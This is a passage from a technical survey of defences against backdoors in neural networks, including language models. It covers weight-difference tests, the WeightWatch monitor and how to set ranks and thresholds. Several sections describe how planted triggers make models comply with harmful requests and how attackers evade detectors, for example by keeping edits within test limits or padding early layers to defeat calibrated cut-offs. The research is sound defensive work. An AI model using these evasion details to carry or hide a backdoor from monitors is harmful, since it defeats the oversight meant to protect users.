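The team tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with six networks, including two vision transformers. Each model contained two to eight triggers, all leading to the same class. The defence reduced the ASR from 94.2–99.8% to an average of 2.07% and lowered clean accuracy by an average of 1.24 points. The accuracy figures need some caution because the paper reports 99.1% clean accuracy for ResNet-18 before the defence, well above the 93% to 95% in most other studies described here, but only about 94% after the defence in its own validation test.

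In a further experiment, the team calculated the directions from four types of trigger and tested them on four others. The ASR was 2.14% on the new triggers and 0.85% on the known ones. This is a good result, but the new triggers belonged to the same attack and had the same target class. The shared directions may represent the target class more than any trigger, in which case the defence could also make real pictures of that class harder to recognise. Measuring accuracy for each class would show whether this happens.

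### Weight analysis across many models

The largest body of evidence on weight-based detection comes from TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that began work in 2020. Its teams had to decide whether a model contained a backdoor, which they call a Trojan, and a later phase added methods for removing it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results.

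Methods that look for statistical anomalies in the weights were fast and worked best on smaller models, especially when the teams had a reference set for comparison. They were much less effective on large, complex architectures, where the traces of a backdoor were no longer statistically significant, possibly because a few altered weights barely change statistics that cover a whole model. Scores for individual rows might lose less of this signal, but a larger model also has more harmless rows that can exceed a cut-off by chance. If the scores are normally distributed, a cut-off of three standard deviations would flag about one harmless row in 740, which is about six of the 4,810 neurons in a ResNet-18 but more than a thousand in a model with a million neurons.

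Clean models can also contain what Reese and colleagues call natural Trojans. For example, a network may learn to associate cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker can exploit this shortcut much like a planted trigger. A neuron that supports the shortcut could have large weights and react strongly to a small change in the picture, so CLP might flag it even though nobody had tampered with the model. Clean gradients might not prevent this mistake, because if the defender's few clean pictures contain no grass, the gradients would not account for the weights on that feature.

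Trigger inversion, which reconstructs the trigger from the model, was arguably the most successful approach in the programme as the models grew. It takes much more computation than weight analysis, but if the reconstruction is accurate, the defender can measure TAC directly and rank the neurons without relying on the size of their weights.

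## Row outliers against a trusted copy of the model

Some defenders have a reference checkpoint, a trusted copy of the model from before the suspected change. They no longer need clean-data gradients to estimate what normal weights look like, because they can subtract the trusted weights from the suspect ones:

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{ref}},\qquad d_i=\|(\Delta W)_i\|.$$

The number $d_i$ is the length of row $i$ of the difference. A z-score then compares this length with those of the other rows in the same matrix.

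In the notation of the earlier derivation, the subtraction leaves $C+B$, where $C$ came from clean examples and $B$ from triggered ones. If nobody has legitimately trained the model since the reference copy was saved, $C$ is zero and every changed row is suspicious. If someone has legitimately fine-tuned it, the subtraction shows what changed but not which changes are normal.

In the four-neuron example used to explain OrthoPurify, $d_i$ would rank the backdoored neuron only third.

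### Rows and directions

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) applies two tests to the weight differences, $\Delta W$, between altered language models and their originals. The row test flags every row with a z-score above 3. The spectral test takes an SVD of each $\Delta W$ and flags the matrix if a large part of the difference lies in very few directions.

Both tests divide up the same total, since

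$$\sum_i d_i^2=\sum_j\sigma_j^2,$$

where $\sigma_j$ are the singular values of $\Delta W$. The row test looks for concentration in a few neurons, and the spectral test looks for concentration in a few directions.

A change to a single row is concentrated in that row and, because it has rank one, in one singular direction. If every row changes by the same small vector, the difference still has rank one, but all the $d_i$ are equal, so the row test finds no outliers. If five rows change in five unrelated directions, the row test can flag all five, but the spectral test may not flag the matrix.

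### Results on seven language models

Tanveer's study covers 18 models from 14 architecture families, ranging from 124 million to 31 billion parameters. The comparison with a reference covers only six of them, plus older records for GPT-2. The table gives the number of altered matrices that each test flagged and whether the altered model produced the attacker's exact output.

| Model | Backdoor worked | Spectral test | Row test | Outlier rows | Highest z-score |
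|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (older records) | Yes | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 3 | 137.86 |
| Phi-2 | Yes | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 3 | 226.27 |
| Gemma-2-2B | No | 22 of 27 | 27 of 27 | 55 | 95.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 23 | 41.84 |
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 20 | 27.92 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | No | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | not given | 104.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | No | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | not given | 91.74 |

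The row test flagged all 40 altered matrices, and the spectral test flagged 34. In Phi-2, only 6,092 of the 2.78 billion parameters differed from the original, and on eight ordinary prompts the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested. Comparing the weights still exposed the change immediately.

The z-scores themselves say little about how strong or dangerous a change is. Suppose $k$ of a matrix's $n$ rows change by equal amounts and the others do not change at all. Each changed row then has a z-score of

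$$z=\sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k}},$$

whatever the size of the change. Phi-2's embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, has 51,200 rows. With one changed row, the formula gives $\sqrt{51{,}199}\approx226.27$, exactly the score Tanveer reports and the highest possible in a matrix of that size. A change a thousand times smaller would have scored the same. The top scores of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B also match the formula, for single changed rows in matrices with 9,216 and 11,008 rows, the widths of their feed-forward layers.

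The formula also implies that the row test fails if a tenth of the rows change equally, because $z$ is then exactly 3 and the test flags none of them. A high score means that a change is isolated, but such a change can come from a failed attack. The three models in which the backdoor did not work all had scores above 90, well above those of Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini, in which it did.

A score based on the median absolute deviation (MAD) does not work for such sparse changes, because the MAD is zero when most rows are identical to the reference, and the score would require dividing by it. The defender can instead list the rows that differ. If the suspect file is supposed to be an exact copy of a release, the defender can detect the alteration sooner with a checksum from a trusted source and go back to the original. The row comparison is then mainly useful for investigating what was altered.

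The two tests probably disagreed on Phi-2 because of how the three outlier rows were split between the embedding and the output projection, the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores. When only one row of a matrix changes, a single direction accounts for the whole difference, a share of 1. The share in the output projection was about 0.735, so at least two of its rows must have changed, which leaves one for the embedding. The spectral test would therefore have flagged the embedding and missed the output projection. In Gemma-2-2B, the row test found 55 outliers in 27 matrices, about two per matrix, so the same effect may explain the five matrices that the spectral test missed.

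Tanveer also pruned the least active 1% of selected rows, as in Fine-Pruning but without retraining. Phi-2 still produced the attacker's output after 1% was pruned, but not after 5%. Llama-3.2-3B stopped producing the exact output at 1%. Low activity was therefore a less reliable guide to the altered rows than comparison with the original model.

Some of Tanveer's simulated attackers knew the tests and tried to keep their changes within the limits. None of the nine completed attempts produced the intended output. One attempt used Qwen2.5-7B, where the attack had also failed without these restrictions. Tanveer does not treat the results as proof that the tests withstand informed attackers.

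### Harmless fine-tuning also produced outliers

In the seven comparisons above, almost all the weights were identical to the reference. A harder test used three altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. One had a few matrices edited directly, one had learned a backdoor from poisoned training data, and one had been harmlessly fine-tuned. The detection rule flagged any model with large row outliers or spectral concentration.

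| Version | Altered matrices | Highest z-score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | 3 | 20.43 | Yes |
| Backdoor from poisoned data | 196 | 14.64 | Yes |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 196 | 14.08 | Yes |

The harmless model's highest score was almost five times the cut-off and only 0.56 below the highest score of the model trained on poisoned data. Both models had changes in the same number of matrices, which contained the same 87.7% of the parameters. A cut-off of 14.5 would separate the two models, but one could choose it only after knowing which one was poisoned.

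The spectral test was bound to have trouble here because both models were fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that limits the change in each matrix to a low rank, in this case 16. A matrix with thousands of rows and columns therefore changes in at most 16 directions, even if all the training data are harmless. Tanveer notes that harmless adaptation can produce this kind of concentration.

Harmless training can also repeatedly favour the same parts of a network. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* ranked every token in a model's vocabulary by how strongly the weight changes from fine-tuning acted on it. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model had a correlation of 0.78. Much of what stands out in a weight difference therefore comes from the original model, so the paper compares each score with scores from several clean fine-tunes. Tanveer does not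 report whether the harmless and poisoned models had the same outlier rows. If they did, those rows would be weak evidence of the backdoor.

The control is only one harmless model, trained on 1,299 examples, while the poisoned model was trained on 2,599. Both went through their data three times, so the harmless model had about half as much training. One harmless model is enough to show that a flag does not prove a backdoor, but not to estimate a false-alarm rate.

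Tanveer also tested the models' behaviour by sampling 39 outputs from each of the two backdoored models under varied settings, without supplying the trigger. The attacker's target phrase appeared in 31 outputs from the model trained on poisoned data and in none from the directly edited one. Tanveer's complete scanner labels a model "backdoored" only if its output contains suspicious content, such as a request to run a program. Weight anomalies alone are not enough.

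### Microsoft's advice on comparing checkpoints

In November 2026, Microsoft advised organisations to compare every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, the reasoning is that legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted neurons involve large changes to a few weight vectors. Microsoft's researchers tested detection on backdoors they had planted themselves.

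This advice suits directly edited models, such as the first version of Llama in Tanveer's control, where only three matrices had changed. It is less useful for backdoors learned from poisoned data, because such training also changes weights broadly. A defender who only checked how widely the changes were spread could not tell Tanveer's poisoned and harmless models apart.

A z-score is also a poor way to apply the advice, because it does not measure how much of the total change lies in a few rows. Suppose fine-tuning changes the 3,000 rows of a matrix by an average length of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A row with a z-score of 14 has changed by 2.4, but it accounts for only

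$$\frac{2.4^2}{3000\times(1^2+0.1^2)}\approx0.19\%$$

of the squared change. In a direct edit of three rows, those three rows account for all of it. The share of $\sum_i d_i^2$ in the largest few rows would therefore separate these two cases much better than the highest z-score. Tanveer does not report this share, so it is unknown how far apart the three Llama models would have been.

Legitimate fine-tuning can also hide an edit. An edit might change the same three rows by 1.2 each before the model is fine-tuned as in this example. If the edit and the fine-tuning changed each row at right angles, the combined changes to these rows would have an average length of $\sqrt{1^2+1.2^2}\approx1.56$. That gives a z-score of 5.6, lower than the 14.08 in Tanveer's harmless model. Without fine-tuning, the score would be about 32.

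Microsoft also recommends using advanced AI agents to inspect weights. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects that the announcement gives no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for such audits. He adds that catching experimental modifications does not show that an auditor would catch an attacker who had planned to evade it.

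### What the strongest directions reveal

The rows of a weight difference show where a model changed. Its singular directions can give some idea of what the model learned. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use these directions to monitor a fine-tuned language model while it runs. For an activation $a$ that enters a layer, the fine-tuned and base matrices give outputs that differ by

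$$W_{\text{suspect}}\,a-W_{\text{ref}}\,a=\Delta W\,a=\sum_j\sigma_j\,u_j\,(v_j^{\top}a).$$

Fine-tuning therefore moves the output mainly along the vectors $u_j$ with the largest singular values. Zhong and Raghunathan take the top 20 of these vectors from each of the two matrices in every layer that write the attention and feed-forward outputs to the residual stream. One could also rank neurons by the entries of these vectors, as in Clean & Compact, but Zhong and Raghunathan do not.

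The monitor, WeightWatch, measures the cosine similarity between each direction and the model's activations at every token, and records the lowest and highest values from normal use. If a new input produces a value outside this range, the monitor flags the input and widens the range. It can also remove the unusual direction from the activations before the next layer receives them, which pushes the model back towards its normal behaviour.

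False alarms become rarer as the monitor sees more inputs. Among $n$ normal inputs, each is equally likely to have the highest value for a given direction, so the newest has a $1/n$ chance of setting a record high, and the same chance of setting a record low. With $t$ directions, the chance that it causes a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 monitored directions, so this bound falls to 1% only after 256,000 inputs. In the backdoor experiments, the measured false alarm rate on ordinary conversations was between 0.2% and 0.7%.

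Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger. Most of the backdoored models complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. In seven of the nine combinations, the monitor flagged more than 99% of triggered conversations by the end of the model's reply. The figure was 93.3% for a group of 15 fully fine-tuned models with several triggers each, and 66.7% for a LoRA model with several triggers. (The paper's text gives the range as 93% to 100%, which leaves out this last result.)

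Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low figure to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the conversations used to set the normal range. The result was much better with different trigger words. If a trigger occurs in ordinary traffic, the monitor can learn to treat the backdoor as normal, much as a contaminated clean set can put the trigger inside the clean-gradient subspace.

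Five of the models had learned their backdoors through poisoned reinforcement learning from human feedback. WeightWatch flagged between 98.7% and 100% of triggered prompts in each, with a false-alarm rate below 2%. A simpler monitor, which measured how much the fine-tuned model's activations differed from the base model's, flagged 11.5% in one of these models and 97.4% in another. The directions therefore contained information beyond the size of the difference.

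In one of the five models, a single direction from an early layer cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful. It was the 12th strongest direction of its matrix, so a monitor that kept only the top ten would have missed it.

The strongest directions also reflect harmless training. Zhong and Raghunathan passed a million conversations through three popular models and examined which conversations produced extreme values. Some directions responded to mathematics, refusals, emoji or prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Qwen 2.5 7B had 26 directions related to emoji, while the other models had one or two. Qwen also used emoji in half of 50 suitable replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

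These directions describe real effects of fine-tuning, but they don't capture every effect. Political content made up at least 1.7% of the sampled OLMo training data, yet no direction matched it. The researchers suggest that a topic's presence in the data may not be enough to change the model's behaviour. Interpreting a direction also requires inputs that match it. If no conversation contains the trigger, the search for extreme values cannot reveal it, so WeightWatch is better at stopping a backdoor in use than at finding one before deployment.

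### Working without a reference checkpoint

A defender with no trusted copy cannot calculate $\Delta W$. Tanveer points out that scoring rows by the suspect weights alone would be a different method and would need its own validation. Each row's length would then include everything the model had learned, so a change that stands out against thousands of exact zeros in $\Delta W$ could be hidden by the ordinary differences between rows.

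If the developer publishes a LoRA adapter separately, the defender can measure the weight change without the original model, because the adapter contains the change itself. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that calculating a norm-based score for an adapter with 196 parts took less than a second on one processor thread. If the developer merges the adapter into the model and publishes only the result, the defender needs the original weights to recover the change.

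Experiments without a reference have had mixed results. When Zhong and Raghunathan skipped the subtraction, detection ranged from perfect in some models to nearly random in others. Tanveer's scanner can skip the weight comparison and look for triggers and suspicious outputs. In a set of 22 models, it identified four of the five backdoored ones, but it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". Tanveer had refined the scanner's rules on the same 22 models.

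*Lazare, veni foras* (2026), the research behind Microsoft's warning, gives more reason for optimism. Its detector scores each neuron in the last feed-forward layer by the lengths of its incoming and outgoing weight vectors, then uses the most extreme neuron's score as the model's score. Both this detector and AI auditors could identify edited models without a reference copy, although Tanveer notes that the detectors also produced false positives. The edited models were all variants of three base models, so the results may not carry over to other models or kinds of backdoor. One of the researchers, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights.

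## How the choice of rank and threshold changes detection

A defender who searches for backdoored neurons by projection has to choose the rank $k$, which determines how many directions count as explained by the clean data, and the cut-off, which determines how far a row must lie from the others before the method flags it. Methods without an SVD need only the cut-off. In either case, a defender without the trigger can't measure the attack success rate (ASR), so they can't tell whether a setting has worked.

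### Three rules for the rank

In the six-neuron layer used earlier, the clean gradients have singular values of 10, 6, 0.2 and 0, and the third direction is the patch input. The table shows how the results for the backdoored row, $(2,1,3,0)$, change as $k$ increases. Its last column gives the score based on the median absolute deviation (MAD).

| Rank | Residual, backdoored row | Largest residual, other rows | Position of backdoored row | MAD score |
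|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 6th | −2.2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 4th | −0.6 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1st | 16.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 6th | −3.0 |

Only one value of $k$ reveals the backdoor. Below it, ordinary weights that the projection should have explained swamp the patch weight, and above it the projection removes the patch weight too. (The score of −3.0 at $k=3$ might attract attention in a search for unusually small residuals, but only because the example gives this row no leftover starting weight on the fourth input.)

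The simplest rule is to fix $k$ in advance. GradSentry keeps 16 directions, and WeightWatch keeps 20 per matrix. However, a fixed $k$ can cover very different shares of the dimensions in different layers. In ResNet-18, a filter has 27 weights in the first layer and 4,608 in the last convolutional layer, so 16 directions would cover 59% of the dimensions in the first and 0.3% in the last.

A second rule keeps as many directions as it takes to reach a chosen share $q$ of the squared singular values:

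$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_r^2}\ \ge\ q.$$

In the example, the first two directions account for 136 of the 136.04 total in squared singular values, or 99.97%. Keeping 99% therefore gives $k=2$ and detects the backdoor, while keeping 99.99% gives $k=3$ and misses it. If the shares were computed from the plain singular values instead, the first two directions would account for 16 of 16.2, or 98.8%, so the 99% rule would give $k=3$.

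The number of directions the 99% rule keeps depends on which pictures the defender has. If the defender stacks the gradients, each picture with a bright corner adds to the squared singular value of the patch direction. Once that value rises from 0.04 to about 1.4, the rule keeps the direction and the backdoor disappears from the residuals. If a few difficult pictures dominate the gradients, a single direction may reach 99% by itself, and the rule then leaves most of what the clean task uses in the residuals.

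A third rule is to cut the spectrum at its largest gap. The drops between neighbouring singular values are 4, 5.8 and 0.2, so cutting at the largest drop gives $k=2$. If the defender compares ratios instead, the ratio of 0.2 to 0 is infinite and the rule gives $k=3$. On a computer, the last value would probably be tiny instead of exactly zero, but the ratio would still be enormous. The defender therefore has to discard negligible values before comparing ratios, which requires another cut-off.

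A large gap after $\sigma_k$ is preferable because it limits how far the measured subspace can be from the true one. In the bound used to justify OrthoPurify, the sine of the angle between the two subspaces is at most the error in the gradient divided by that gap. With an error of 0.1, the subspace can be off by about 1° for $k=2$ and by 30° for $k=3$, so with $k=3$ a fresh sample of clean pictures could noticeably change the residuals. If the singular values decline gradually, no value of $k$ offers this protection.

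One could also avoid a sharp boundary by multiplying a row's component along $v_j$ by $\lambda/(\sigma_j^2+\lambda)$, which removes more of the stronger directions. This replaces the choice of $k$ with a choice of $\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$, the backdoored row keeps a residual of 2.9 and the largest harmless residual is about 0.6. With $\lambda=0.01$, the backdoored row's residual falls to 0.6, level with the largest harmless one.

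### Scoring the six residuals

At $k=2$, the residuals are 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 3.0. Their mean is 0.88 and their standard deviation 0.95, so the backdoored row has a z-score of

$$\frac{3.0-0.88}{0.95}\approx2.2,$$

which is below the common cut-off of 3. The median is 0.5 and the MAD is 0.1, so its MAD-based score is

$$\frac{3.0-0.5}{1.4826\times0.1}\approx16.9.$$

A larger residual would not have helped the z-score much, because the number of rows limits it. Let $d_i=s_i-\mu$ be the deviations of $n$ values from their mean. They add up to zero, so the largest one, $d_1$, equals minus the sum of the other $n-1$. The square of a sum of $n-1$ numbers is at most $n-1$ times the sum of their squares, so

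$$d_1^2\le(n-1)\sum_{i\ge2}d_i^2=(n-1)\big(n\,\mathrm{sd}^2-d_1^2\big).$$

Collecting the terms with $d_1$ gives

$$z_1=\frac{d_1}{\mathrm{sd}}\le\sqrt{n-1}.$$

Here sd is the population standard deviation, which divides by $n$. With six rows, the highest possible score is 2.24, and the backdoored row is already close to it. A cut-off of 3 can't flag anything in a layer with ten rows or fewer.

The limit rarely matters for hidden layers, which usually have hundreds of rows, but it matters for the output layer, which has one row per class. Iwahana and colleagues compare z-scores across classes to find the one with an unusually small shift. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the attacker's class scored between −2.35 and −2.92 for six attacks, close to the limit of −3. They used a cut-off of −2.0 there and −3.5 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. A cut-off of −3.5 could never flag a class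 on CIFAR-10 because it is beyond the limit.

The CIFAR-10 cut-off of −2.0 would have raised a false alarm on Tiny ImageNet, where the lowest class in a clean model scored −2.45. The lowest score tends to be more extreme when there are more classes. The lowest of ten values from a standard normal distribution averages about −1.5, and the lowest of 200 averages about −2.7. The attacker's class on Tiny ImageNet scored between −4.18 and −6.85, so a cut-off of −3.5 separated it clearly.

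Scores based on the MAD can become unstable when all the values are nearly the same. This happened in *Temporal Poisoning* to an index that compared the size of the smallest trigger needed for each class. It would also happen with residuals of 0.499, 0.500, 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.510. Their MAD is 0.001, so the last row scores 6.4 although its residual is only 2% larger than the others. This makes false alarms likely in clean models, where nothing should stand out.

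*Temporal Poisoning* remedies this by setting the MAD to at least 5% of the median and capping the resulting index. With this minimum, the row of length 0.510 scores about 0.3. The backdoored row in the earlier example still scores 16.9, because the MAD there is already 20% of the median. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* similarly replaces the smallest fifth of its standard deviations with a common minimum.

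### False alarms in a large model

Suppose a clean model has 32 layers of 4,096 rows each, or 131,072 rows in total. If the row scores follow a normal distribution, about one in 740 will exceed a threshold of three standard deviations above the mean, giving about 177 false alarms.

A higher cut-off reduces this number but also misses weaker backdoors. In the earlier example with random starting weights, a weak backdoor component moved a row's score about two standard deviations above the average, and a strong one moved it about seven. The table assumes that the scores of backdoored rows average 2 for weak backdoors and 7 for strong ones, and that they vary as much as the scores of harmless rows.

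| Cut-off | Expected false alarms | Weak backdoored rows found | Strong backdoored rows found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,982 | 50% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 177 | 16% | almost 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 2% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.1% | 98% |

For the strong backdoor, a cut-off of 5 is clearly better than 3. For the weak one, every cut-off is poor. A cut-off of 2 flags half of the backdoored rows along with thousands of harmless ones, while a cut-off of 4 flags almost no rows of either kind.

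How much a false alarm matters depends on what the defender does next. Suppose a model has ten strong backdoored neurons and a cut-off of 3 finds them all. They make up about 5% of the 187 flagged rows. Pruning all 187 removes only 0.14% of the neurons and may do little harm, unless some of them are essential to the clean task. But the list is almost worthless as evidence that the model has a backdoor. If the rows are independent, the number of false alarms varies by about 13 from model to model, so ten extra rows would not stand out.

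Real residuals need not follow a normal distribution. If harmless scores followed a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the cut-off of 3 would flag about 940 rows instead of 177. A defender therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on clean models rather than looking it up in a table.

### Published cut-offs on other models

Few published cut-offs come from a calculation like this. Researchers usually chose them in experiments on models whose triggers they knew. Iwahana and colleagues provide a test of how well such settings carry over. They ran older defences on six attacks, with clean data equal to 5% of the training set. They used the original cut-off of three standard deviations throughout for Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP), which prunes filters with unusually large weights, but set a separate cut-off for each dataset for Adversarial Neuron Pruning and Reconstructive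 Neuron Pruning.

The table gives average clean accuracy followed by average ASR. The network is ResNet-18 except in the third column. GTSRB contains traffic signs.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7%, 99.7% | 92.2%, 99.5% | 94.2%, 99.0% | 62.2%, 99.8% |
| Fine-Pruning | 93.5%, 19.6% | 91.4%, 13.6% | 94.8%, 65.4% | 58.5%, 33.4% |
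| CLP | 75.7%, 29.3% | 50.4%, 9.8% | 80.8%, 52.0% | 52.6%, 1.8% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 89.9%, 49.3% | 33.8%, 25.0% | 84.2%, 59.4% | 36.9%, 80.9% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 93.6%, 62.7% | 57.6%, 41.0% | 87.6%, 14.5% | 53.8%, 11.2% |

The same cut-off for CLP was too lenient for some models and too strict for others. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it left an ASR of 33.1% for BadNets and 30.5% for the blended pattern. For the Trojan attack, it lowered the ASR to 1.2% but also reduced accuracy by ten points. The result was worst for WaNet, where pruning reduced clean accuracy to 10.2% and left the ASR at 100%, apparently because the network assigned almost every image to the attacker's class. Without WaNet, CLP's averages would be 88.8% for clean accuracy and 15.2% for ASR.

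Results on Tiny ImageNet allow a rough comparison of two cut-offs. Zheng and colleagues lost only one point of accuracy with a cut-off of five standard deviations, while Iwahana and colleagues lost almost ten points with a cut-off of three and ended with practically the same ASR. The stricter pruning seems to have removed useful filters without lowering the ASR further, although the two teams tested different models and attacks.

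The effect of a threshold can depend as much on the network as on the dataset. With a threshold of 0.7 on CIFAR-10, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning hardly changed the accuracy of ResNet-18 and left most of the backdoors in place. On ResNet-50, it lowered average accuracy by more than 34 points, and the BadNets model still had an ASR of 100%. Adversarial Neuron Pruning used thresholds from 0.001 on Tiny ImageNet to 0.4 on GTSRB, but the average ASR stayed near 50% or higher in every column but one.

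Clean accuracy is a poor guide to the right cut-off. On GTSRB, CLP lowered the BadNets model's accuracy from 95.1% to 93.7%, but the ASR was still 93.0%. A defender who lowered the cut-off until accuracy began to fall could not tell that the backdoor had survived.

Two-Stage Backdoor Defense (TSBD), the unlearning method, also did much worse than in the original experiments, although Iwahana and colleagues zeroed the same shares of neurons and weights. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the average ASR was 47.4% and clean accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 2.2% and 91.7% in the original experiments on a closely related network. The selection rule may not be the cause, because they also replaced the original fine-tuning, which used a gradient penalty, with ordinary fine-tuning after the original lowered accuracy too much.

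Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning avoids a cut-off by pruning 30 filters in every model, but a fixed number doesn't suit every model. Thirty may be too few if the backdoor is spread across many filters, and in a clean model all 30 would be harmless.

OrthoPurify's cut-off is an angle, and lowering it from 50° to 20° defeated an attacker who had trained against the method. The best cut-off also depends on the rank $k$ of the subspace. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, a random direction typically makes an angle of 84° with a ten-dimensional subspace, 72° with a 100-dimensional one, and 50° with one of about 410 dimensions. Raising $k$ therefore makes every direction look more like clean training, so a cut-off chosen for one rank won't suit another.

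Backdoors are even harder to remove from object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a picture and label each one. A backdoor can make a detector mislabel an object or miss it entirely. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) adapted Fine-Pruning and three other standard repairs to these models in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, using about 5% of the training data as clean examples. The best of the four left a median attack success rate of 94.5% on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday scenes, and 65.3% on a set of traffic signs.

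Dunnett and colleagues' own method, which fine-tunes the detector on pictures with small, deliberately harmful changes to one object, reduced these figures to 16.3% and 3.7%. The largest change the method allows to any pixel behaves much like $k$. A limit of 8 out of 255 brightness levels worked best overall. For two of the three architectures, smaller limits removed less of the backdoor, and a limit of 32 also did worse. Dunnett and colleagues suggest that large changes produce many errors unrelated to the attack.

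For object detectors, even the attack success rate (ASR) depends on a threshold. A detector reports an object only if the object's score exceeds the threshold, so an attack that makes objects vanish succeeds when it pushes their scores below it. Lowering the threshold would recover some of these objects but also cause more false detections on ordinary images.

### Ranking neurons without a cut-off

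When a repair fails, either the method has ranked the wrong neurons first or it has ranked the right ones first and put the cut-off in the wrong place. A researcher with the trigger can test the ranking separately. Let $A_K$ be the top $K$% of neurons by trigger-activated change (TAC), and $B_K$ the top $K$% by the method's own score. The overlap, which Iwahana and colleagues call TAC coverage, is

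$$\mathrm{coverage}(K)=\frac{|A_K\cap B_K|}{|A_K|}.$$

A random ranking has about $K$% coverage, and every ranking reaches 100% when $K=100$, so small values of $K$ are the most informative.

Iwahana and colleagues measured coverage in the network's last internal representation. Among the existing methods, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning was relatively stable, with high coverage at small $K$ on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but low coverage on Tiny ImageNet. Their own method ranks neurons by how much each would have to change for the network to classify clean images as the attacker's class. It had high coverage at small $K$ on all three datasets, but it relies on identifying that class correctly first.

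Coverage did not predict how well pruning worked. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning ranked many of the right neurons first on CIFAR-10 but left an average ASR of 62.7%, whereas on Tiny ImageNet its ranking was poor and the ASR was only 11.2%. The cut-off probably explains the difference. The method lost only 0.2 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, which suggests that it pruned very little there, but it lost more than eight points on Tiny ImageNet.

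A better ranking also left the ASR high. When Iwahana and colleagues pruned by their own scores, at the 20% ratio they had chosen for Fine-Pruning, the ASR still averaged 46.0% on CIFAR-10 and 35.0% on GTSRB. Fine-tuning the pruned networks on clean data raised the ASR in several cases. For BadNets on GTSRB, pruning lowered it to 0.3%, but fine-tuning then raised it to 98.8%.

The backdoor's return suggests that earlier layers still responded to the trigger and that training reconnected them to the output. Measuring TAC coverage in a single layer would not detect this. Iwahana and colleagues got much better results by using the same scores differently. They trained the network to classify inputs correctly even when its last representation shifts towards the attacker's class, and the average ASR fell to 2.4% on both datasets.

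### Calibration on clean models

A defender who has several clean models can measure false alarms directly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* does this for fine-tuned language models. Its statistic is the maximum, across the early layers, of the token scores described earlier. The threshold is the highest value of this statistic among clean models that were not used to compute those scores.

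The statistic exceeded this cut-off for every backdoored model in the main tests, but training at a quarter of the usual learning rate caused false alarms for two clean models, which scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the cut-off. Rescaling each model's weight changes, layer by layer, to the median size found in clean models reduced false alarms from two of six clean models to none. The test still flagged every backdoored model in that run.

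Six models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 39%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no false alarm among six. The cut-off itself also depends on how many clean models set it. If the scores of clean models are equally likely to come in any order, a new one exceeds the highest of $m$ earlier ones with probability

$$\frac{1}{m+1}.$$

For one of the three base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the cut-off came from a single clean model, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 50% under this assumption. A rate of 1% would require 99 clean models.

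More calibration can also make detection worse. The highest score that a clean model produced varied by a factor of 16 between layers, so scores from a noisy layer could outrank those from an informative one. In one backdoored model, scanning layers 14, 16 and 18 ranked a trigger token first, while scanning layers 0 to 20 missed it. Dividing each layer's scores by the highest clean score in that layer, to correct for this variation, reduced the number of ordinary backdoored models in which the method named a trigger token from eight out of eight to three.

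The layers with the highest clean scores also had the strongest trigger signal, because both grow with how much fine-tuning changes a layer. Dividing by the noise therefore removed much of the signal too. The noise estimates were also unreliable, since two clean models could differ by a factor of two to three in the same layer.

An attacker can exploit a calibrated cut-off. One version of the method ignored layers whose weights had changed too little. The limit was 0.8 times the smallest change seen in any clean model, relative to the clean median. Attackers could plant the backdoor without touching the early layers, then add harmless changes to those layers large enough to exceed the limit. The method then recovered the trigger in none of eight models. Even without an attack, adding more clean models could weaken the limit, because the smallest change could only fall or stay the same.

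### When no cut-off can work

Better calibration can't separate scores that have nearly the same distribution. Let $P$ be the distribution of a score in clean models or rows and $Q$ its distribution in backdoored ones. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same set of values:

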